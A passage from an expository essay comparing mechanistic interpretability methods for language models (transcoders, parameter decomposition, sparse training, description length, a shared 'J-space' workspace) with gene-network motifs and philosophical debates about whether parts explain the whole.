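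Each graph also applies to only one prompt. One could draw a general diagram from the transcoder's weights, but nearly all its features have some connection through the residual stream. Some of the strongest connections join features that are never active together and so never affect the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target is active. For example, a weight of 5 becomes 0 if the two features are never active together, and a weight of 0.5 becomes 1 if the multiplier is 2. After this correction, many more of the strongest connections made sense. But the corrected diagram depends on the texts used to measure activity, so different texts could produce a different diagram of the same model.

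### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders divide a model's activity. *Parameter decomposition* divides its weights instead, by writing them as a sum of components, only a few of which the model needs for any given input. The attribution-based version, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, pursues three aims together: the components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple. A small table of weights shows why the second aim matters:

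| | From input a | From input b |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| To output 2 | 1 | 2 |

We can split this table by its columns, so that one component handles a and the other handles b. Or we can make one component with 1.5 in every cell and another with 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Each pair adds up exactly to the original table, and all four components are equally simple, since the rows of each are multiples of a single row.

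If a and b never occur together, the column split is better, because each input needs only one component. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the other split is better, because its second component outputs zero for (1, 1) and its first outputs zero for (1, −1). As with the general diagram of the transcoder's features, which division is right depends on the inputs and not only on the weights.

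The attribution-based method estimates which components the model needs for a given input, using gradients that measure how much the output would change if a component changed slightly. Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey followed it in 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition, which learns to predict which components are unnecessary for an input and then tests the prediction by removing random amounts of them. Both methods have recovered the mechanisms of small artificial networks, including features in superposition. These are fair tests because the mechanisms were already known, but they can't show that a large language model has components of this kind. If the components add up exactly to the model's weights, nothing is left over, though researchers may still be unable to say what some of the components do.

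### Training a model to have small circuits

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make transformers easier to analyse by training them so that nearly all their weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. Suppose each layer has 1,000 units, and each unit normally takes input from every unit in the layer before. If each unit keeps only ten inputs, a researcher who traces an output back through two layers has at most 10 + 100 units to examine, instead of 2,000.

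The circuits they found for simple tasks were much smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and often contained units with an obvious meaning, but sparser models are less capable for their size. Making the sparse models larger improved this trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping the circuits understandable.

The method creates separable parts by training, so it can't show that ordinary models contain them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, noting that the method analyses the new model directly and does not explain an existing one. This is like building a toggle switch on a plasmid, where the engineer knows how the circuit works because they controlled what went into it. That would be enough if companies were willing to use models trained this way, but at present such models are weaker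 than ordinary ones.

### The shortest faithful description

Each of these methods can divide the same model in several ways, so researchers need a way to choose between divisions. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the explanation with the shortest description, provided that it is faithful to within a chosen tolerance and that combining the parts according to their connections gives the whole. Network scientists had already used description length to decide which subgraphs to treat as motifs.

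They divide the length of a description into two terms. *Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to list the parts and their connections. *Interpretation complexity* is the length needed to relate those parts to concepts people understand. A new way of dividing the model is an improvement only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity.

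The worked example is a linear classifier that has 64 inputs and produces two scores for animals and two for colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each part or connection takes 16.

| Division of the classifier | Parts and connections | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single table of weights | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| An intermediate stage that feeds both the animal part and the colour part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
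| The same stage, feeding only the animal part | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step cuts a connection that the colour part did not need. This shortens the description however many bits each part or connection adds, because it removes both a connection and some weights. But if each part or connection added more than about 75 bits, the single undivided table would be the shortest of the three descriptions and, by this criterion, the classifier should not be divided.

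We can also make the description shorter than 1,744 bits. The intermediate stage turns 32 inputs into four numbers, and the animal part turns those into two scores. Because both steps are linear, a single table of 64 weights can replace them. That leaves 128 weights and seven parts and connections, or 1,136 bits. But this description omits four numbers that the model computes, so the shortest description of a model's behaviour may not show how the model produces it.

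Researchers can merge two parts of a model into one if the new division has to match only the behaviour of the whole model, but not if it has to match every original part. Gauderis and colleagues classify ordinary transcoders under the stricter requirement and attribution graphs under the looser one. The looser requirement lets a feature span several layers, but makes it harder to say which part of the original model that feature corresponds to.

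Interpretation complexity is harder to measure because it depends on who reads the explanation. In practice, researchers have to minimise representation complexity and hope that shorter descriptions are also easier to understand. The paper supports this hope with a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The conjecture is the main reason to expect the method to produce explanations people can use, though the paper's proofs don't rely on it.

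### A part that many computations share

All the methods above look for parts that do limited jobs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something that many different computations use. They began by looking for internal representations of words that a model is ready to produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

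J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h is the residual stream, t is a position in the text and t′ is the same position or a later one. This measures how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. Combining it with the weights that turn the final layer into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The activations that a few of these directions (usually no more than 25) can build make up what the team calls the *J-space*. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations.

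The team chose these directions for their effect on later words, so changing them predictably changes what a model reports. More surprisingly, it also affects unstated steps in reasoning. Given a prompt asking for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", Claude Sonnet 4.5 output 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", it output 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such replacements produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time.

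The rest of the activations matter much less for such steps. The team built another representation of each intermediate concept without using the J-space, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Exchanging the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, although that part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance. Exchanging the outside part changed the answer as predicted in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when the team also held the relevant J-space contents fixed. Most of the outside part's effect therefore came from changing the J-space at later layers.

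Many computations can use the same contents. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, a single exchange gave the predicted answer 76 times, and an exchange at double strength gave it 101 times. The method worked well for countries but poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or doesn't use the directions for number words to calculate.

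A shared workspace has advantages as well as drawbacks for explaining a model through its local circuits. If 20 circuits write to the workspace and 30 read from it, a researcher may need to understand 50 connections to the workspace instead of 600 between pairs of circuits. And if each reading circuit responds to "China" in the same way whichever circuit wrote it, we can predict the effect of a new writing circuit from what we already know about the reading circuits. Researchers who study motifs hoped that circuits would combine in this way.

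But the workspace is not a module, since it interacts with a large part of the model. Simon's picture of the economy had the same problem, because consumption was linked to most of the other clusters. Ablating the workspace would damage many tasks without showing that any of them happens there. Two unrelated tasks could also appear to share a circuit because both use the workspace, which is another reason to want a stricter baseline for Merullo and colleagues' 78 per cent overlap. Circuits might also interfere with one another by competing for the workspace's limited capacity, as genes compete for ribosomes. Gurnee and colleagues saw some competition, but do not know how closely it resembles the competition described in theories of the brain's workspace.

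Some processing bypasses the workspace. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" was present in the J-space during all these tasks, but it affected only some of them. A researcher who found the direction for "Spanish" and tested it only by asking the model to name the language would have a circuit that explains that answer but not how the model writes the next sentence.

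## 2011–2026: The argument over whether parts explain the whole

Whether explaining one of a model's answers counts as understanding the model is partly a philosophical question. Philosophers of biology argued over a similar question in the 2010s, with gene-network motifs as a main example. AI researchers later argued about the aims of mechanistic interpretability. In both disputes, people can agree on what the experiments found and still disagree about what to conclude from it.

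### Leaving out detail and leaving out surroundings

In 2013 the philosophers Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued that motif models explain by leaving out detail. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of what a mechanism does depends on its organisation, meaning which parts act on which others, and hardly at all on what the parts consist of.
2. A model that includes only the organisation shows what this behaviour depends on, whereas a full list of molecules would obscure it.
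3. So a motif model can be a finished explanation, and not just a sketch that still needs the chemistry.

The delay in the feed-forward loop supports them. In the formula, the delay depends only on the rate at which the cell loses Y and the ratio of Z's threshold to Y's steady level, so any two proteins with the same rate and ratio give the same delay, whatever their chemistry. But the model still has to include the ratio and the gate at Z, and a diagram of three arrows shows neither.

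A motif model also leaves out the rest of the cell. We can ignore a protein's chemistry once we have measured the few numbers it determines, but that argument doesn't justify ignoring the protein's surroundings unless they leave those numbers unchanged. Sometimes the surroundings do change them, as in the earlier example of extra binding sites.

Green, Serban and colleagues (2018), in *Network Analyses in Systems Biology*, mention two further omissions in network diagrams. The diagrams represent every interaction as a relation between two unchanging objects, and molecules as evenly spread through the cell, although a molecule's location is often crucial in a developing embryo.

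### Searching without a function in mind

Biologists traditionally look for a mechanism by starting from something an organism does, identifying the system responsible and dividing it into parts. Green, Serban and colleagues point out that motif researchers instead start by screening a map of the whole network, and need no information about what any part does. Motif researchers still assume near-decomposability and need experiments to test the functions they compute, so Green, Serban and colleagues treat motif search as an extension of the older methods.

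This claim is about discovery and is easier to defend than a claim about explanation. A search method only has to find interesting loops more often than picking genes at random would. It can do that even if critics are right about the choice of random networks, provided that researchers check the results in ways that account for what the diagram leaves out.

Green, Serban and colleagues take the arabinose experiment as evidence that a motif keeps its computed function inside living *E. coli* cells, but report doubts about more complex organisms. In response, biologists such as John Tyson and Béla Novák worked out the ranges of parameters in which particular motifs behave as expected, which limits the claim of constant function to those ranges.

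Green's *When one model is not enough* explains why the arabinose result was informative. Alon's group had used five kinds of model: a graph of the known interactions, an algorithm that counts patterns, a set of randomised networks, equations for a single motif, and living bacteria with fluorescent reporters. The equations describe the loop alone, but in a bacterium it is surrounded by hundreds of other interactions, any of which could have changed its behaviour. The match between equations and bacteria was evidence that they hadn't, which a second simulation of the isolated loop could not have provided.

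A mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour can be just as useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ring of three mutually repressing genes that Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built in bacteria in 2000. Their equations predicted regular oscillations, but the cells oscillated irregularly. Researchers then added random fluctuations to the model, and the results suggested that noise may be an inherent feature of such oscillations in living cells.

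Serban (2020), in *Exploring modularity in biological networks*, defends a more modest role for network models. Researchers can use them to raise new questions, supply concepts and show that something is possible, even without a specific hypothesis to test. One of her examples is a 2002 study of metabolism by Erzsébet Ravasz and colleagues. Metabolic networks have tight clusters, which suggest separate modules, but they also have hubs with links all over the network, which suggest that there are no separate modules.

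Ravasz and colleagues showed that one network can have both hubs and clusters. They started with four nodes, all linked to one another, and chose one as the centre. They then made three copies of this group and linked the three outer nodes of each copy to the original centre. The original centre now has 12 neighbours, and 12 of the 66 possible links among those neighbours exist, or 18 per cent. An outer node in one of the copies has four neighbours, and five of the six possible links among them exist, or 83 per cent. Repeating the procedure produces larger hubs, and clusters within clusters.

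The team then grouped the chemicals in *E. coli* metabolism by how many neighbours they share. The groups mostly matched known chemical classes, such as lipids and amino acids, but their boundaries sometimes differed from those of the standard biochemical pathways. In Wimsatt's terms, this is mild descriptive complexity, because two ways of dividing the same system produce nearly the same boundaries.

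The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Serban's paper for the idea that biologists are revising the concept of modularity rather than abandoning it. They now look for modules in the structure of a whole network instead of starting from a known function. But a cluster found this way may still depend heavily on its neighbours. Serban accepts that network models have to be combined with experiments to settle how modularity relates to properties such as robustness.

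### One function from two motifs

Fang (2020), in *Multiple Realization in Systems Biology*, brings motifs into an older debate in philosophy. Philosophers call a function *multiply realised* if different underlying structures perform it in different ways. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2016 that this is common in human-made objects but rare in nature. By their standard, a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one count as two realisations because they use different mechanical principles, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork.

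Fang's natural example of multiple realisation is a pair of motifs, a gene that represses itself and the incoherent feed-forward loop. Both bring a protein to its steady level faster than simple regulation would. Fang argues that they are different kinds because their wiring differs, each recurs, and each still works reasonably well when detached from its network. They perform the same function, and the differences in wiring are relevant to how they do so. Since both motifs occur in bacteria, yeast and humans, Fang concludes that multiple realisation is not rare in nature.

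A short calculation raises doubt about whether the two motifs work in different ways. Suppose a gene at first makes its protein ten times as fast as needed to maintain its steady level, and repression cuts production only after the protein has passed half that level. The protein then reaches the halfway point in 0.07 half-lives, the time calculated earlier for the incoherent loop, whether the repressor is the protein itself or a second protein. Both motifs overproduce at first and then cut back, so Polger and Shapiro could reply that the motifs are more like the steel and aluminium corkscrews.

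Fang only briefly mentions a better candidate, which works on a different principle and has a different drawback. A cell with simple regulation can respond faster if it breaks the protein down faster. To match the speed of the other two circuits and keep the same steady level, it would have to raise both production and breakdown about 13.5-fold, and keep them that high for as long as it needs the protein.

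Even if Fang is right that several structures can have the same function (multiple realisation), it doesn't follow that one structure has the same function everywhere (constancy). The premise about detachment doesn't establish constancy either, because a mutually repressing pair that works when detached can still lose its memory in a larger network. Researchers have to test a motif within the larger network to find out whether it keeps its function there.

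Fang also assumes that motifs recur because selection favoured them, citing evidence that different species evolved the same motifs independently. The simulations of gene duplication put this assumption in doubt. Fang leaves open whether convergent evolution also explains why two different motifs speed up a response.

### Objections from the whole network

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several critics, including the philosopher Ulrich Krohs, who warn about inferring functions from automated pattern-finding. Mazurie and colleagues' work on yeast illustrates the risk, since some of the motifs they found were idle or non-existent. Such cases show that a pattern needs independent support before anyone assigns it a function, but not that cells lack functional units.

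The biologist Sui Huang (2011) went further and questioned whether anyone can meaningfully isolate such units from the workings of the whole network. He favours what the encyclopedia calls a "global" approach, which represents the activity of all the genes as a single point in a space with one dimension per gene. Over time the point moves towards one of the network's attractors. The network's structure limits the paths it can take, much as the laws of motion limit the paths of planets.

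In this picture, what a cell does depends on which attractor it is in, and an attractor is a state of the whole network. Huang's conclusion that no smaller unit can explain what the cell does doesn't follow from this, because any system can be described globally, whether or not it is decomposable. For example, in a network of ten separate mutually repressing pairs, each attractor is a state of all 20 genes, yet every pair settles independently of the others.

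To support the conclusion, someone has to show that the parts of a particular network interact too strongly to separate. The survey by Kadelka and colleagues gives Huang some support, because most of the published gene networks in it had a single central module that their theorem could not divide.

In *Beyond networks*, DiFrisco and Jaeger (2019) argue that gene regulatory networks fail to give a mechanistic and dynamic understanding of development. They identify three problems: genetic determinism, the poor correspondence between a network's structure and its function, and the use of static diagrams to represent causes that unfold over time. The gap genes illustrate the second problem, since circuits with the same wiring act as a switch in one part of the embryo and as a damped oscillator in another.

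DiFrisco and Jaeger still recommend decomposition, in which researchers identify the parts of a mechanism and then use a dynamic model to reconstruct the chain of events. They therefore disagree with Levy and Bechtel less than one might expect. Alon's group explained the delay with equations that include rates and thresholds, and DiFrisco and Jaeger would probably not object to that explanation, provided that it is tested in the cell. Their criticism applies to people who offer only the three-arrow diagram as an explanation.

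### How studying parts alone hides their surroundings

Wimsatt's list of reductionist biases helps to explain why researchers may overlook the surroundings even when they know that these could matter. Several of the biases concern ordinary habits of good research:

- Researchers describe a relation as if it were a property of one part. Calling a pair of genes "a memory" is an example.
- They look for the cause of a behaviour inside the system first. The third stable state of the toggle switch came from the growth of its host cell, where someone studying only the two genes would not have looked.
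- They simplify the surroundings before they simplify the parts. The bi-fan study used about 30 rate equations for four genes and reduced most of the cell to a fixed supply of polymerase.
- When a model fails, they add detail to the parts before they add detail to the surroundings.
- In experiments, they hold the surroundings constant or don't record them, and so can't discover that the parts depend on them.

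Each habit is reasonable, because nobody can model or measure everything. But they all bias the results in the same direction, and the last one removes the evidence that would show the bias from the others.

Suppose a cell makes a protein only when gene A is on and condition B holds, and each happens half the time, independently of the other. If B varies freely, A alone accounts for a third of the variance in the protein, B alone for another third, and their interaction for the rest. If B never holds, A accounts for none of the variance. If experimenters always keep B in place, A accounts for all of it, so they will attribute the whole effect to A and won't be able to tell from their data that B matters.

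The same habits affect claims about what a motif is good for. Green describes a method that Alon's group called *inverse ecology*, which uses an organism's motifs to infer the environment in which it evolved. Suppose a bacterium uses 1 unit of resources per minute to make certain enzymes. The enzymes bring in 3 units per minute during long signals but nothing during short signals, which last 15 minutes. A loop that delays production by 20 minutes saves 15 units on each short signal and loses a net 40 on each long one. The loop therefore benefits the bacterium only if short signals are more than about 2.7 times as common as long ones.

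The loop's usefulness thus depends on its environment. We can infer the environment from the loop only if we assume that selection made the loop close to optimal. Green notes that critics dispute this assumption because motifs may be by-products of how genomes change. She thinks the comparison with engineering helped biologists by suggesting what to look for, but also hinders them by encouraging them to neglect causes other than selection.

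### The dispute over what interpretability is for

For AI researchers, whether parts explain the whole also affects how they should spend their time. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that complex systems are hard to explain through small mechanisms, and that the search for such mechanisms in AI models was misguided. One reconstruction of their argument is that a large model's behaviour comes from an enormous number of interacting parts, while people can understand only fairly short explanations. An explanation short enough to understand would leave out too much, so on this view researchers should begin with a model's higher-level properties.

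A model's size alone doesn't determine how much a short explanation of it must leave out. A million-word explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would have one word for every million parameters, but it may lose little if the model consists of many repetitions of the same parts, or of parts that hardly affect one another. The ten rotated curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, need only one description and a list of angles.

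The argument therefore depends on how decomposable models are, and the evidence from attribution graphs and the circuits in GPT-2 small is mixed. The argument is also weaker when the goal is to explain one behaviour rather than the whole model, although partial explanations have their own risk, as in the small network with two correct circuits.

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would pursue more pragmatic goals. It would choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on concrete tasks, rather than aim for a nearly complete account of how a model works. Earlier that year, the team had reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than *probes*, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations.

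A pragmatic researcher doesn't need to know whether parts explain the whole, since a probe can be useful either way. The team could be right about priorities even if models turn out to be decomposable, because decomposing them may still be too slow. But a test task holds a model's surroundings fixed, one of the habits Wimsatt warned about. A probe for harmful intent may do well on a set of test requests by detecting something that merely accompanies harmful intent in that set. Testing it on very different requests reduces this risk, though researchers have to guess which differences matter.

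Leo Gao, whose team had trained the sparse models at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious aim in the same month. A central reason to keep reverse-engineering models is that an explanation of why a model does something should hold up better in new conditions than a correlation. Explanations still need testing in those conditions. The simple rule for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, "discard the repeated name", failed when both names were repeated. But because the explanation stated a rule, researchers knew which prompts were likely to break it, which they could not have learned from a probe that only outputs a score.

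Iwan Williams and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also in 2025, that the field should work with philosophers to clarify its concepts and methods. At least one distinction from the debate over motifs is useful here, between leaving out a circuit's details and leaving out its surroundings. Researchers leave out the surroundings when they ablate everything outside a circuit. Levy and Bechtel's defence of leaving out detail does not cover this, so a circuit that works alone still has to be tested in the full model.

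A proposal from April 2026 calls for a theory of learning based on coarse quantities instead of individual mechanisms, which would avoid the need to choose circuits. This could work for the same reason that one thermometer per pair of rooms was enough in Simon's kind of system, where the differences within each pair soon average out. Such a theory might predict how a model's average error falls during training, but it would probably not explain why the model gave the name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Results from the fly-larva model suggested a similar division between the overall size of a response and the routing of particular signals.

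### Do a model's perspectives line up?

Wimsatt developed his two concepts of complexity for organisms, so applying them to AI models extrapolates from his definitions. We can divide a language model from at least four perspectives: its architecture (layers, heads and neurons), its features (directions in its activity), the tasks it performs, and its training history (when each ability appeared). Earlier findings suggest how well these divisions match.

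| Perspectives | Do their parts line up? |
|---|---|
| Architecture and features | Poorly. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and one feature can involve many neurons. |
| Architecture and tasks | Partly. Two tasks that look quite different shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. |
| Features and tasks | Partly. Changing the "Spanish" direction changed what the model reported about a text but not the language in which it continued. |
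| Architecture and training history | Partly. The types of head that a task needs appeared at similar stages of training, but individual heads sometimes lost their roles to others. |

On this evidence, language models are descriptively complex. Interactional complexity is harder to judge because it requires causes in one perspective to have effects in another. In the toggle switch with a third stable state, cell growth and gene regulation are separate processes that affect each other. But a feature is a combination of neuron values, so it is not a cause separate from the neurons.

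A model's weights, input and architecture are enough to calculate its output. By Wimsatt's definition, a single pass through the model is therefore no more interactionally complex than the isolated network of 300 genes.

People who want to understand the model can't get far with that calculation, so they turn to features. Then we have to ask whether features are enough to predict later features. Suppose two neurons hold the values x₁ and x₂, neither of them negative, and a feature is their sum. The next layer computes

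- x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂
- x₂′ = 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂

The new sum is 0.8x₁ + x₂. If the feature is 1 now, it will be somewhere between 0.8 and 1 in the next layer, and we can't say where without looking at the neurons. If the 0.3 were 0.5, the new sum would always equal the old one, and we wouldn't need to look at the neurons.

Real features seem to be more like the first case. An attribution graph needs error nodes and the original model's attention patterns, so explaining an answer requires information from both features and architecture. The model is interactionally complex relative to the features found so far, and the size of the remaining error roughly measures how complex. Better features could reduce that error. Kamath and colleagues moved part of the explanation from the architecture to the features by explaining attention patterns in terms of interactions between features.

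Whether the parts explain the whole also depends on what we want to explain, as Wimsatt said it would. We don't need a model's training history to calculate its next word, since the weights already contain whatever effect that history had. But we may need it to explain why a model has backup heads, or to predict which heads will change roles if training continues. And the weights aren't enough to predict what a model will do over a long conversation, because its later input depends partly on what other people write.

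### Where the comparison with organisms breaks down

One advantage of studying an AI model rather than an animal's nervous system is that all the weights are visible. A map of a worm's synapses doesn't show where neuromodulators act, so a biologist can always suspect a missing cause. In a single pass through a model, no causes are missing, and researchers can record every value. This lets them avoid the bias of not recording a circuit's surroundings, although they still have to decide which of billions of values to examine.

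Experiments on models are also quick. If 20 factors in a circuit's surroundings could each take one of two values, there would be about a million combinations. At 100 runs per second, a computer could try them all in about three hours, whereas a laboratory that tested 100 combinations a day would need about 29 years. Researchers who test a circuit on only one kind of sentence therefore have less excuse than biologists for holding the surroundings constant. But with 40 such factors, the computer would need about 350 years, and researchers can vary only the factors that someone has thought of.

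The third advantage is that developers can retrain a model to be sparser and easier to divide. Synthetic biologists do something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some respond to biological complexity by rewiring genetic circuits to be more modular, and others have reduced a bacterium's genome to 473 genes, and the cell still functions and reproduces. But a rewired circuit has to work inside a cell that evolved, while training can make an entire model sparse. The developer controls how many connections the model has but not what the resulting circuits do, which someone still has to find out.
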